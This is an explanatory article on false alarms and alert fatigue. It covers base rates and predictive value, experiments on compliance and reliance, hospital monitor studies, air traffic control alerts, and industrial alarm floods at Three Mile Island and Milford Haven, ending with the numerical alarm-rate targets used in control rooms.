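A company that can accept neither thousands of needless visits nor missing six in ten failures needs more evidence about each pump. It could follow up every vibration alert with a temperature reading and send a technician only if both sensors flag the pump. Suppose that the temperature sensor has a hit rate of 90 percent and a false alarm rate of 1 percent, and that its mistakes are independent of the vibration sensor's.

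The vibration sensor flags 9.5 of the ten failing pumps in a million checks, and the temperature sensor confirms 90 percent of those, leaving 8.55. The vibration sensor also flags 10,000 healthy pumps, of which the temperature sensor confirms 1 percent, or 100. Requiring both sensors to agree raises the predictive value from 0.1 percent to about 8 percent but lowers the overall hit rate from 95 percent to 85.5 percent.

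The company could also have cut its false alerts to 100 by raising the threshold on the vibration sensor, but it would then have caught only 60 percent of the failures. The temperature reading works better because it provides information that the vibration sensor doesn't. It also costs little, since the company needs it for only about 1 percent of pumps.

These figures depend on the two sensors making unrelated mistakes. A healthy pump that moves a thick liquid might both vibrate more and run hotter than usual. In that case, many of the pumps that set off false alarms on the vibration sensor will also set them off on the temperature sensor. The predictive value then depends on the temperature sensor's false alarm rate among healthy pumps already flagged for vibration, which may be far above its rate among all healthy pumps. If the temperature sensor wrongly confirms 20 percent of them instead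 of 1 percent, 2,000 false alerts remain and the predictive value is only 0.4 percent. If it wrongly confirms all of them, the predictive value is no better than with the vibration sensor alone, and the company catches fewer failures.

Shared misses raise the overall hit rate when the company sends a technician only if both sensors flag a pump. If the temperature sensor misses every failing pump that the vibration sensor misses, the rate is 90 percent instead of 85.5. Shared misses lower the hit rate when the company sends a technician if either sensor flags a pump. With unrelated mistakes, this arrangement would catch 99.5 percent of failures but produce about 20,000 false alerts. With fully shared misses, it would catch 95 percent, the same as the vibration sensor alone.

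The company has to run both sensors on the same pumps and count how often they are wrong together, because testing each one separately would not reveal the overlap. The same applies to any staged system, including one in which an AI model reviews alerts from a similar model.

Some systems repeat a check instead of adding a different one. Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues (2012), in *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting*, built software that searched the records of heart-surgery patients for unusual treatment decisions, such as an unexpected drug order. A statistical model estimated how improbable each decision was, given what doctors had done for similar patients. The software then scored the decision again using the patient's condition at the next daily time step and kept the lower score, so it raised an alert only if the decision looked unusual both times. Experts in critical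 care reviewed 222 of the alerts and judged between 25 and 66 percent of them to be true. The share varied with the kind of decision and was highest for the strongest outliers.

The repetition removes alerts about decisions that look odd only briefly. It is less likely to remove an alert about a correct treatment that was rare in the old records, since the same kind of model will probably flag it again. The high predictive values are probably due largely to the base rate. Hauskrecht and colleagues cite estimates that medical errors affect about 6 percent of hospital patients or more, which makes them far more common than the failures in the pump example.

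The person who responds to an alert can also gather more evidence before acting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that hackers are such a small share of users that acting on every signal is expensive, while ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It proposes "waiting-time policies" instead. Waiting makes sense for a suspicious user who has done little damage so far, but is much harder to justify when the alert is about something that will fail within minutes.

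### A share of alerts is not a base rate

Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* that the constraint Axelsson described remains a primary cause of alert fatigue, in which people's responses weaken after too many alerts that needed no action. As evidence, they cited a measurement from one security centre, where only about 0.01 percent of daily alerts were linked to a real attack.

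The figure comes from *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (2024), in which Yang, Chen and colleagues studied network alerts at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. The center's monitoring software raised 14,429,534 alerts between December 2020 and July 2022, about 25,000 a day. Yang and colleagues linked 1,114 of these alerts to successful attacks.

This 0.01 percent is a share of alerts, like the 0.1 percent of alerts in the pump example that point to a real failure. It is not a base rate, which would be the share of attacks among everything the software examined, like the 1 in 100,000 pumps that are failing. The centre's log of network connections is several orders of magnitude larger than its alert log, so the share of all events that belonged to an attack was probably much smaller than 0.01 percent.

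The 0.01 percent does become a base rate for a further filter that sorts the alerts, because the alerts are then the cases it examines. If that filter had a hit rate of 95 percent and a false alarm rate of 1 percent, fewer than 1 percent of the alerts it passed on would be linked to a successful attack.

The figure is also based on just three attacks. One of them produced 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts, because the intruder took over a database server and used it to scan other machines and try passwords on them. The other two produced 13 alerts, or about one in a million. The 0.01 percent therefore depends mostly on how many alerts one intruder set off, and it would have been far smaller with the same detector if that intruder had set off fewer.

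The remaining 99.99 percent included real attacks that had failed, which Yang and colleagues put at 27 percent of the alerts. Another 49 percent were "benign triggers", where the software had correctly matched a rule but the centre had an acceptable explanation, such as a security test it had ordered. The researchers could not explain the other 24 percent. The software's predictive value was at least 27 percent if it was meant to detect attempted attacks, but about 0.01 percent if it was meant to detect successful ones, so anyone calculating a predictive value has to decide first what counts as a failure.

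### Why hit rates are hard to know

Every calculation so far has started from a supposedly known hit rate. A company can measure its false alarm rate fairly easily, because it has thousands of false alerts to count. The hit rate is harder to measure, because the company has very few failures to count and may never learn about some that the detector missed.

Suppose that the pump sensor catches all ten failures in its first million checks. Its observed hit rate is 100 percent, but a sensor with a true hit rate of 74 percent would also catch all ten about one time in twenty. To show with the usual 95 percent confidence that the true hit rate is above 95 percent, the company would need the sensor to catch 59 failures in a row, which would take about six million checks. The company would also have to be sure that there were no unnoticed failures among the pumps that triggered no alert. This is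 harder to establish for intrusions, because people eventually notice a broken pump but may never notice that an intruder has copied files and left.

At the Illinois centre, network alerts did not reveal 4 of the 11 known successful attacks between 2018 and 2022. Account owners noticed two of the four, and other people or tools found the rest. The observed hit rate was 64 percent, but with so few attacks the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 31 to 89 percent. The true rate may also be lower than 64 percent, since Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the unexplained alerts could include attacks the centre missed, and other attacks may have caused no alert.

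The base rate has the same problem. Axelsson called the probabilities in his example subjective and wanted future researchers to measure them. An error in the base rate also affects the cost rule. If a failure is ten times as common as the company believes, evidence a tenth as strong is enough to justify an alert.

Testers can make up for the shortage of real failures by staging them, much as airports project images of weapons into real bags. In the largest evaluation that Axelsson reviewed, experimenters inserted attacks into simulated traffic on an artificial network. Detection rates fell sharply for kinds of attack that were new to the detectors. False alarm rates did not rise to match, but Axelsson suspected that the experimenters had varied the attacks and not the ordinary traffic. A staged test measures the hit rate only for the failures that testers thought to stage, and a detector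 may do much worse on unexpected ones.

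## How people respond when most alarms are false

A lenient threshold like the one for the pumps is useful only if technicians keep responding to the alarms. Psychologists use the term "cry-wolf effect" for cases where false alarms lead people to respond late or not at all. They have produced the effect repeatedly in laboratories, but it is harder to identify in hospitals, where most alarms need no action and nurses have several reasons for answering slowly.

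### Compliance and reliance

In papers from 2001 and 2004, the human-factors researcher Joachim Meyer distinguished two ways of depending on an alarm system. Compliance means acting when the system signals a problem, such as braking at a collision warning. Reliance means carrying on without checking while the system is silent, as when a driver adjusts the radio because no warning has sounded.

In principle, false alarms should make people less willing to act on an alarm (compliance), and misses should make them less willing to trust the absence of one (reliance). As false alarms accumulate, an alarm is less likely to signal a real failure, but the trustworthiness of silence depends on how often the system stays silent during a failure. If the pump sensor never missed a failure, technicians would have no reason to inspect pumps it hadn't flagged, even if it flagged many healthy ones.

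Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether people's compliance and reliance are independent. Thirty-two students used a joystick to hold a drifting target in place while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge. In each 30-second trial, they had to press a key if the gauge left its permitted range, which happened in half of the trials. One group had no aid, and a second had a voice alert that spoke whenever the gauge went out of range, and only then.

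The remaining students had aids that were right in only 60 percent of trials, and the researchers told them which kind of mistake to expect. One aid caught all 40 failures in the 80 test trials but gave false alarms in 32 of the 40 normal trials. The other never gave a false alarm but caught only 8 of the 40 failures.

Misses reduced only the students' reliance on the aid, as the theory predicts. Students whose aid missed failures responded to its alarms in 0.37 seconds on average, about as fast as those with the perfect aid. They also checked the gauge themselves and caught 95 percent of the failures that the aid missed, but they did worse at tracking.

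False alarms made students slower to respond to true alarms and worse at tracking while the aid was silent. Students whose aid gave false alarms took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, while students with no aid reported the same failures in 0.91 seconds. The first group was probably slower because they checked the gauge before believing the spoken alarm, yet they still wrongly accepted about a third of the false alarms. They also tracked poorly during silence, even though silence always meant that the gauge was in range. Their average tracking error was 243, compared with 182 in the group whose aid missed failures and 98 and 131 in the other two groups. The difference between 243 and 182 could be due to chance.

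Dixon and colleagues suggested that false alarms are easier to notice than misses. A user recognises a false alarm within seconds but may never learn of a miss, so the user may conclude from the false alarms that the aid is bad at everything. Interruptions could also explain the result, since the false-alarm group heard 72 alerts and the perfect-aid group only 40. Each group had only eight students, but an earlier experiment had a similar result. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked the eyes of people flying a simulated drone and found that frequent false alarms drew their gaze towards the gauges and away from their other tasks.

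Lowering an alarm's threshold to avoid misses may slow people's responses to true alarms and worsen their work between alarms. The operators Bainbridge described mostly had to watch, so they would notice the second effect less than a pilot or a nurse would.

### Answering only some of the alarms

People who cannot check an alarm have to decide how many to answer. In 1995 Bliss, Gilson and Deaton had volunteers respond to alarms of varying reliability while working on another task. About nine in ten answered roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true, which is called probability matching. Someone who expected a quarter to be true would answer about a quarter. Most of the others answered all of the alarms or none.

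Probability matching is a poor strategy for anyone who cannot tell true alarms from false ones. Suppose that 10 alarms in 100 are true and a person matches that rate by answering 10 at random. On average, one of those 10 will be true, and the other nine failures will go unanswered. If a missed failure is worse than nine wasted responses, the person should answer every alarm, and if it is less bad, they should answer none.

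Answering only some alarms can be a very good strategy for someone who can tell which ones are likely to matter. Fernandes, Miles and Lucena (2020), in *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information*, cite Tanner's finding that nurses answer about 10 percent of alarms if they believe 10 percent are true. But Tanner also found that nurses consider how ill the patient is, how long the signal lasts and how unusual it is for that device to sound. Depending on how well these clues identify the true alarms, a nurse who answers one alarm in ten might miss nine emergencies out of ten or none at all, so the response rate alone doesn't show how much harm the false alarms have done.

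### Can a poor alarm be worse than none?

In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, students with the false-alarm aid had a sensitivity of 2.04, compared with 3.03 for students without an aid. In a 2007 synthesis of 20 studies, Wickens and Dixon estimated that people do worse with an aid than without one when its reliability is below about 70 percent.

The 70 percent reliability that designers sometimes treat as a minimum standard does not transfer to rare failures. Reliability in these studies generally meant the share of all cases in which the aid was right, including those in which it was correctly silent. The pump sensor easily meets that standard, at 99 percent, but a sensor that never sounded would also meet it because failures are so rare.

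Reading the figure as a predictive value of 70 percent would not help either, because it would rule out nearly every alarm for a rare failure, including worthwhile ones such as the pump alarm at its most lenient threshold.

The students did well without an alarm because the gauge failed in half the trials and they had little time to grow bored. People watching for a failure that happens once a year do much worse, so even a bad alarm is more likely to help them. The laboratory results show that an alarm can make people worse at a task they already do well. Whether a particular alarm for a rare failure does this has to be measured, and the measurement should include the consequences of each missed failure.

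### Why hospitals report such different shares of false alarms

A bedside monitor tracks measurements such as heart rate, breathing, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when one crosses a set limit. Published figures for how many of these alarms are false vary widely. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* (Lu, Kuo and colleagues, 2024) cites one study that classed 15.3 percent as false, another that reported 43.6 percent false positives, and an estimate that 85 to 99 percent need no clinical intervention.

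Much of the difference comes from what researchers count as a false alarm. Some count only alarms that are wrong about the patient, for instance because a sensor has slipped off a finger. Others also count alarms that are correct but need no action, as when a crying child's heart rate briefly passes the limit.

In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues judged the same alarms at a children's hospital by two standards. They called an alarm valid if it correctly identified the patient's condition, and actionable if it also led, or should have led, to treatment or a bedside consultation. In intensive care, 75.6 percent of 1,014 alarms about patients' conditions were valid but only 12.9 percent were actionable, so either 24 or 87 percent were false, depending on the standard. On a general ward, either 61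 or 99 percent were false. The gap was widest for heart-rate alarms in intensive care, of which 95 percent were valid and 1 percent were actionable.

Some alarms are neither clearly true nor clearly false. Fernandes and colleagues describe a 1994 study by Lawless, in which staff of a children's intensive care unit classified 2,176 alarms over a week. They judged 68 percent to be false and 5 percent to be significant enough to change treatment. Another 26 percent were set off by staff handling patients, such as moving a child who was wearing a sensor. Counting these as false raises the share of false alarms to 94 percent.

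The share of alarms that are valid also depends on the kind of alarm. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) had nurses classify 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms, from a study of 461 adults in intensive care. Results for rhythm alarms are a poor guide to other alarms. In the intensive care unit that Bonafide and colleagues filmed, fewer than 3 percent of alarms for non-critical rhythms were valid, compared with 83 percent of those for low oxygen.

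In *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions*, Paine, Goel and colleagues compared only the share of alarms that were actionable, because researchers varied so much in how they judged whether an alarm was valid. That share ranged from under 1 percent to 26 percent in adult intensive care and from 20 to 36 percent on adult wards. In children's units it was 13 percent or less.

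The definition of a false alarm also determines which remedy could work. If perfect sensors had eliminated every invalid alarm in Bonafide and colleagues' data, the actionable share would have risen only from 13 to 17 percent in intensive care, and from 1 to less than 3 percent on the ward. The remaining nonactionable alarms sounded because a limit really had been crossed, so preventing them would require different limits, a delay before the alarm sounds, or a decision not to monitor that patient.

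### How quickly nurses respond

Bonafide and colleagues also put up to six small cameras in each patient's room and measured the time from an alarm until the nurse entered or looked in through a window or door. They timed only alarms that could signal a threat to life and that sounded while no clinician was in the room. They compared these times with the number of non-actionable alarms the same patient had set off in the previous two hours.

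| Unit | Non-actionable alarms in previous two hours | Alarms timed | Half answered within | 90% answered within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 0–29 | 70 | 1.6 min | 18.6 min |
| Intensive care | 30–79 | 122 | 6.3 min | 22.5 min |
| Intensive care | 80 or more | 27 | 16.0 min | 32.0 min |
| Ward | 0–29 | 159 | 9.8 min | 25.0 min |
| Ward | 30–79 | 211 | 11.6 min | 44.6 min |
| Ward | 80 or more | 58 | 8.3 min | 63.8 min |

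In intensive care, the median response time was ten times as long after 80 or more non-actionable alarms as after fewer than 30. On the ward, the median hardly changed and was shortest in the group with the most alarms, but the slowest responses became much slower.

These results are consistent with alarm fatigue, the hospital term for alert fatigue. But the study had only 36 nurses and 40 patients, too few for the researchers to adjust for workload or severity of illness. A child whose monitor has sounded 80 times in two hours has probably kept the nurse busy. The nurse may also have looked in several times and found the child well, which is a good reason not to hurry to the next alarm.

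The same group then filmed 100 children and 38 nurses on one ward for 551 hours, which gave them enough data to analyse several influences on response time together. According to HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*, nurses took 1.2 minutes to respond to an alarm for a lethal heart rhythm and 10.4 minutes to respond to others. Response times grew by 15 percent with each hour of the shift, which would roughly triple them over eight hours. Nurses were about twice as fast if an earlier alarm for the same child had required intervention, although HealthExec's summary swapped the response times for the two cases. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, where the study took place, reported that nurses answered actionable alarms in under a minute on average.

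Once the researchers had allowed for these influences, the number of non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours no longer predicted response time. This weakens the most natural reading of the earlier study but does not rule out alarm fatigue, because a two-hour count measures only recent exposure. MacMurchy, Stemler and colleagues (2017) call this count a proxy for acute alarm fatigue in *Acceptability, Feasibility, and Cost of Using Video to Evaluate Alarm Fatigue*, an article on their filming methods. The researchers in the later study suggested that long-term exposure may matter more, such as that of a nurse who has spent five years on a ward where 99 percent of alarms need no action. Nurses with less than a year's experience did respond faster, as expected if long-term exposure slows responses, though they may also have been less sure which alarms could wait.

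Research on adults is similarly mixed. Paine and colleagues describe a study by Voepel-Lewis and others in which nurses on an orthopaedic ward took 58 seconds to respond to patients with the most alarms and 42 to 45 seconds to respond to the rest. Exposure to false alarms made no measurable difference. In *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) analysed how long staff in three Swedish emergency departments took to confirm 396,011 alarms. The median was 11 seconds for high-severity alarms and 132 seconds for low-severity ones. Staff took one second longer to confirm high-severity alarms for every 128 extra alarms an hour, and one second longer to confirm low-severity alarms for about every five extra. Staff can confirm an alarm without examining the patient, however, so these times show that someone noticed the alarm but not that anyone checked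 for danger.

### Air traffic controllers

Wickens and colleagues looked for a cry-wolf effect outside medicine in a 2009 study, *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*. Air traffic control software displays an alert on the controller's screen when it predicts that two aircraft will pass too close to each other. The researchers examined records of nearly 500 such alerts from American control centres, and nearly half were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no sign that they ignored true alerts or responded to them more slowly. Controllers had often told a pilot to change course before the alert appeared.

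Roughly half of these alerts were true, compared with 1 percent on the children's ward. That difference is probably part of the explanation, but it cannot be all of it, because in the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, 56 percent of the alarms from the false-alarm aid were true and the students still slowed down.

The size of the delay may explain some of the difference. The students took about 1.3 seconds longer than those with a perfect aid, which matters in a test that times key presses but would be hard to find in radar records. The controllers could also check alerts more easily. Watching the aircraft is their main job, so they can often judge an alert by looking at the two tracks on the same screen. The Philadelphia nurses in the 2015 study were outside the room when the alarm sounded, and most alarms sent them a text message with only a room number and the word "monitor". To learn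 more, they had to stop what they were doing and go to the patient or the monitor.

If this is right, alarms with a low predictive value do the least harm where people can check them with little effort. The study by Wickens and his co-authors does not show that controllers would keep responding if 99 percent of alerts were false, because no centre in it had a false-alert rate close to that.

### What alarm fatigue might be

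The term "alarm fatigue" describes a change in behaviour but not its cause. Nurses may become desensitised and react less to a repeated sound, as people who live beside a railway stop noticing the trains. They may notice the alarm but judge from experience that it probably doesn't matter. Or they may want to respond but be busy with another patient.

Each explanation predicts something different. If nurses are desensitised, they should respond less strongly even to alarms they know are serious, and time away from the noise should restore their response. If they are judging how likely an alarm is to matter, they should respond quickly to the types of alarm and the patients that have needed attention before. If they lack time, their speed should depend on how many patients and tasks they have, and a run of true alarms should delay them at least as much as a run of false ones, because true alarms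 also require them to give treatment.

The evidence from Philadelphia fits fairly well with nurses judging which alarms matter, rather than no longer noticing them. Nurses went quickly to lethal rhythms and to children who had needed help earlier. Other researchers have seen the same selectivity. *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019) reports that nurses used clinical and contextual details to decide how to respond, and that few of their responses led to an intervention. Intensive care nurses in Taiwan told Lu and colleagues that they rushed to red alarms, which signal an emergency, and widened the alarm limits for patients they knew to be stable.

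Workload also matters. Bonafide's group found that nurses with a single patient responded faster than those with more. The orthopaedic study's results fit a shortage of time better than distrust of the alarms, because response times rose with the total number of alarms, not with exposure to false ones. The slowing over a shift is harder to interpret, since tiredness, unfinished work and desensitisation would all produce it.

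Time and judgement are also hard to separate, because a nurse who lacks the time to answer every alarm has to judge which ones to answer. The median filming session in the 2015 study contained 75 alarms, or about 14 an hour for one patient. A nurse with three such patients would face more than 40 an hour and could not walk to each of them and do anything else. Predictive value is a sensible basis for choosing which to answer. With 2 alarms an hour, the same nurse might go to all of them even if 99 percent needed no action.

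On a ward like the one in Philadelphia, a nurse who assumes that an alarm needs no action will be right 99 times in 100. The assumption is reasonable, but it can still kill a patient, because the hundredth alarm may be an arrest. If judgement explains how nurses respond to alarms, telling them to be more vigilant asks them to act against good evidence. The hospital would have to make a larger share of alarms worth answering, or give nurses enough information to tell which ones are.

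Experiments could separate these causes by changing one thing at a time. Researchers could keep the number of alarms and the workload constant and vary only the share of alarms that needed action. Dixon and colleagues did not quite do this, because their groups heard different numbers of alerts. A hospital could also stage a dangerous rhythm on a monitor in an empty room, at different points in a shift, and time how long someone takes to arrive. A better response after a quiet break would suggest desensitisation or tiredness, while an improvement as soon as nurses learned that the hospital had replaced an unreliable sensor would suggest judgement. Adding a nurse to the ward would test whether lack of time was the cause. Staged alarms would also provide enough serious events to measure how often staff miss one, which the filmed studies do not.

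### Reducing the alarms

Most hospital projects have tried to cut the number of alarms. Sowan, Gomez and colleagues (2016), in *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient*, changed 17 settings on the heart monitors of a 20-bed intensive care unit and gave every nurse extra training. They switched off alarms for several kinds of irregular heartbeat and had the monitors average oxygen readings over ten seconds. They also made emergency alarms louder and less urgent ones quieter.

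Over the following ten weeks, alarms fell by a third, from 88 to 59 per patient per day. About nine-tenths of the fall came from kinds of alarm that the team had switched off. The rate of oxygen alarms rose slightly. Of the unit's 39 nurses, 24 completed a survey both before and after, and their attitudes hardly changed. They still reported frequent nuisance alarms that disrupted care and reduced their trust, and half of them wanted more training on the monitors.

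This is less surprising if most of the remaining alarms still needed no action. Suppose 1 alarm in 20 needed action before the change, and the team removed none of those. With a third fewer alarms, about 1 in 13 would need action, so nurses would still find nothing to do after more than nine alarms in ten. Each patient's monitor would still sound about every 24 minutes. The project did not measure response times or missed emergencies, though, so nurses may have responded faster without feeling any differently about the alarms. It also had no comparison unit, and the staff had moved into a new building with new monitors less than three months before the changes.

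The design of the monitors may be part of the problem, because nurses who are expected to fit alarm limits to individual patients have to be able to find the controls. In a later simulation, described in *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems*, Sowan, Staggers and colleagues (2021) asked 30 intensive care nurses to carry out 40 common tasks on the same model of monitor. Only two of the tasks were completed by all 30 nurses. Half failed to deal with a false heart alarm, and half could not change the lower limit for average blood pressure. Most could adjust other blood pressure limits, so the difficulty came partly from where the manufacturer had put each setting.

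Another approach is to wait a few seconds before sounding an alarm, in case the reading returns to normal. *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* reports that 67 percent of the lower-priority oxygen alarms in one intensive care unit for newborns ended without anyone silencing them. A delay would probably prevent some of these. But an alarm can end because a nurse turned up the oxygen, so the project team had to check for this before treating such alarms as unnecessary. Fernandes and colleagues cite studies in which delays reduced false alarms by 25 to 67 percent.

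Fernandes and colleagues propose keeping the alarm and attaching an estimate of how likely it is to be false. Their software bases the estimate on four equally weighted indicators, including the sensor's battery, the age of the electrodes and whether the patient has just moved. This could help nurses choose between alarms, but the researchers tested the software in a simulated unit and did not test whether nurses would choose better with the labels.

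Most of the eight intervention studies that Paine and colleagues reviewed changed several things at once, so it was unclear which change had worked. The best evidence on wider limits comes from a randomised trial that tested the oxygen alarm limit alone, comparing the standard 90 percent with 85 percent. The lower limit produced 61 percent fewer alarms but significantly more episodes in which patients really were short of oxygen.

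The researchers estimated from the trial's data that a 15-second delay would have removed a similar share of alarms, but staff would have learned later of any sudden, severe fall in oxygen. Three of the other studies reported no harm or fewer emergencies after cutting alarms. But serious events are so rare on most wards that a small hospital could make its alarms less safe and see no difference for years.

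## Alarm floods and how control rooms reduce them

Hospital monitors produce needless alarms all day, but the worst trouble in control rooms comes in bursts, which engineers call alarm floods. The operator of a chemical plant may hear only a few alarms an hour for most of a shift, then a hundred within minutes after one piece of equipment fails. Most of the hundred are correct, and many would deserve a response if they came alone.

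### How one fault sets off many alarms

When a pump that supplies coolant to a reactor stops, its own alarm sounds first. The pressure in the pipe falls, then the flow, and each drop triggers another alarm. The tank that the pump was emptying begins to fill. As the reactor heats up, each of its three thermometers triggers an alarm at a high limit and another at a higher one. If a safety system then shuts the reactor down, the equipment downstream runs short of material, which triggers alarms for low flow and low level. Both conditions are normal after a shutdown, but the alarms still sound because engineers chose their limits for normal running.

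Those readings did all cross their limits, so better sensors would not remove the alarms. But the alarms all have the same cause, and most of the later ones add little once the operator knows that the pump has stopped. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), guidance from the British-based Institution of Chemical Engineers, says it is a common pitfall for plants to show the causes and effects of a fault with similar priority.

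A short calculation shows how much the shared cause matters. Suppose that an operator receives one alarm every ten minutes on average, and that each arrives independently of the rest. The number in any ten minutes then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of independent events:

P(k alarms) = e⁻¹ / k!

The chance of more than ten alarms in a ten-minute period is about 1 in 100 million, so the operator would see such a period roughly once in 1,900 years. Real plants have them far more often. In *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance*, Reising and Montgomery (2005) collected records from 37 operator consoles at refineries and petrochemical plants, mostly in North America. The records for most consoles covered only one to three months, but 35 of the consoles had ten-minute periods with more than 30 alarms. Floods therefore come almost entirely from alarms that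 depend on one another, and a plant with a low average alarm rate can still have them.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear station in Pennsylvania opened, as it should, when pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system. It then failed to close when the pressure dropped, and coolant escaped for more than two hours. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. The operators took the light to mean the valve was shut.

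The operators also thought the cooling system was filling with water, because the level they had learned to watch was high, so they cut the emergency water supply from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Much of the reactor core was uncovered for long periods and was severely damaged. The President's Commission concluded that the core would not have been damaged, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left the water running.

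More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes of the Three Mile Island accident, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that recorded alarms fell far behind events and at one point jammed, losing some of the record. Readings on several instruments went off the scale, and some important indicators were on the back of the control panel. One operator later said he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away because it gave him no useful information.

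Burns and Roe had recognised the danger of too many alarms while designing the plant, but never resolved it. A shift supervisor testified to the President's Commission that there had never been fewer than 52 alarms lit in the control room, even on ordinary days. A new light is hard to notice among 52 others, and operators who see alarms lit every day have good reason to think that a lit alarm can wait.

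A shorter list of alarms might not have saved the reactor. The operators misread the state of the plant because the light and the water level were misleading and their training had not prepared them for this kind of leak. Their written procedure for a stuck valve was inadequate too. Operators had also interfered with the emergency water in a similar incident at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, but neither the manufacturer nor the regulator then told other plants what to do. Fewer alarms would have helped if the remaining ones had led the operators to doubt the light. The accident shows that a designer can foresee an alarm flood and still build a control room that produces one, but it is weaker evidence of what a better alarm system would have achieved.

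### Milford Haven

On the morning of 24 July 1994, an electrical storm upset several parts of the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Liquid hydrocarbons kept flowing into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut, and an explosion followed in the early afternoon. The flood of alarms came at the end, with 275 usually reported for the last eleven minutes before the explosion, or about one every two and a half seconds.

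In its case summary *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, Britain's Health and Safety Executive says that the excessive number of alarms made the operators' response less effective. It also criticises screens that gave no overview of the process, poor maintenance, a plant modification that nobody had assessed properly, and attempts to keep the unit running when staff should have shut it down.

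The alarm flood made it harder for the operators to recover from their mistake, but it didn't cause the mistake. By the final eleven minutes, they had been working on the wrong problem for hours, and the best time to stop the accident was before most of the 275 alarms sounded. An overview showing that more liquid was entering the vessel than leaving it could have helped much earlier.

### The numerical limits

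Most of the limits that plants use come from three documents. EEMUA 191 is a guide first published in 1999 by the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, an industry body based in Britain. ISA-18.2 is an American standard, and IEC 62682 is an international one. The IChemE Safety Centre combines them into the following targets for a large plant with a central control room.

| Measure | Target | Poor |
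|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in ten minutes, per console | about 1 | more than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | more than 20 |
| Share of time in a flood | under 1% | more than 2.5% |
| Alarms that have stayed active for about a day or longer | under 5 | more than 20 |
| Share of all alarms that come from the ten most frequent | under 1% | more than 5% |
| Priority of the alarms that sound | about 80% low, 15% medium, 5% high | (none given) |

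A flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. Because the two thresholds differ, a rate that hovers around ten counts as one flood instead of several.

EEMUA's target for long-standing alarms, fewer than ten, is looser than the one in the table. The targets come from the 2016 edition of ISA-18.2 and the 2013 edition of EEMUA 191. EEMUA published the fourth edition of its guide, *Alarm Systems*, in 2024, and the international standard has a newer edition from 2022, so engineers who need exact limits should use the current texts.

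Some of the targets are almost useless for detecting a dangerous flood. The limit of one percent of time in flood allows more than seven hours in a 30-day month. A plant that had a flood like Milford Haven's every month would spend only about 0.03 percent of its time in flood, and the 275 alarms would raise its monthly average by only 0.06 per ten minutes. Of the measures in the table, only the number of alarms in the worst ten minutes would clearly show the problem, and plants find that target the hardest to meet.

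The priority split does not remove the difficulty either. If 5 percent of the alarms at Milford Haven had been high priority, operators would still have received about 14 of them in eleven minutes, more than one a minute, along with the other 261.

### Where the limits come from

Engineers questioned the limit of ten alarms after an upset as soon as it appeared in 1999, and much of the evidence for it came later. Reising and Montgomery describe a 2004 study in which Reising, Downs and Bayn filmed operators dealing with upsets in a realistic training simulator. The researchers counted the different responses operators made to alarms and timed each one. The average, weighted by how often operators made each response, was about 49 seconds per alarm.

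Other research suggested that people should be busy for no more than 80 percent of the time available. Dividing 49 seconds by 0.8 gives about 61 seconds per alarm, or about ten alarms in ten minutes.

The agreement is striking, but it rests on an average. Some alarms need only a glance and a key press, while others require a phone call to someone beside the pump. The original EEMUA guide allowed for this. It described fewer than ten alarms as manageable, but possibly difficult if several needed a complex response. The operators were also in training, where they presumably expected something to go wrong. The estimate is based on how long they took with their existing alarm systems, so a clearer display could change it.

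The limit of one alarm in ten minutes during normal running has a different justification. The IChemE Safety Centre explains that an operator needs about ten minutes to assess a problem, correct it and watch the reading return to normal before taking on the next one. By that measure, the limit of ten alarms in ten minutes during an upset is ten times too high. The two limits are consistent only if operators do less for each alarm during an upset, perhaps acting on it without checking that the action worked. Many upsets also require one action for several alarms, which would make ten alarms easier to handle than ten unrelated problems.

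A survey for the Health and Safety Executive had found an average of about five alarms in ten minutes, and Reising and Montgomery say that this work led to EEMUA's guide. The guide's recommended rate was about a fifth of that average. Members of the consortium behind the 37-console study objected that the limits were the same for a small, highly automated unit and a large one with hundreds of control loops. But an operator can't handle more alarms just because the unit is larger. If a large unit cannot meet the limit, its owner might need to divide it between two operators.

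### What the 37 consoles achieved

In this study, a console meant the part of a plant that one operator normally ran. About a third of the consoles averaged less than one alarm per ten minutes, and about another quarter averaged between one and two. The average across all consoles was 2.3 alarms per ten minutes, and the median was 1.77. Reising and Montgomery concluded that plants could meet the limit for normal running.

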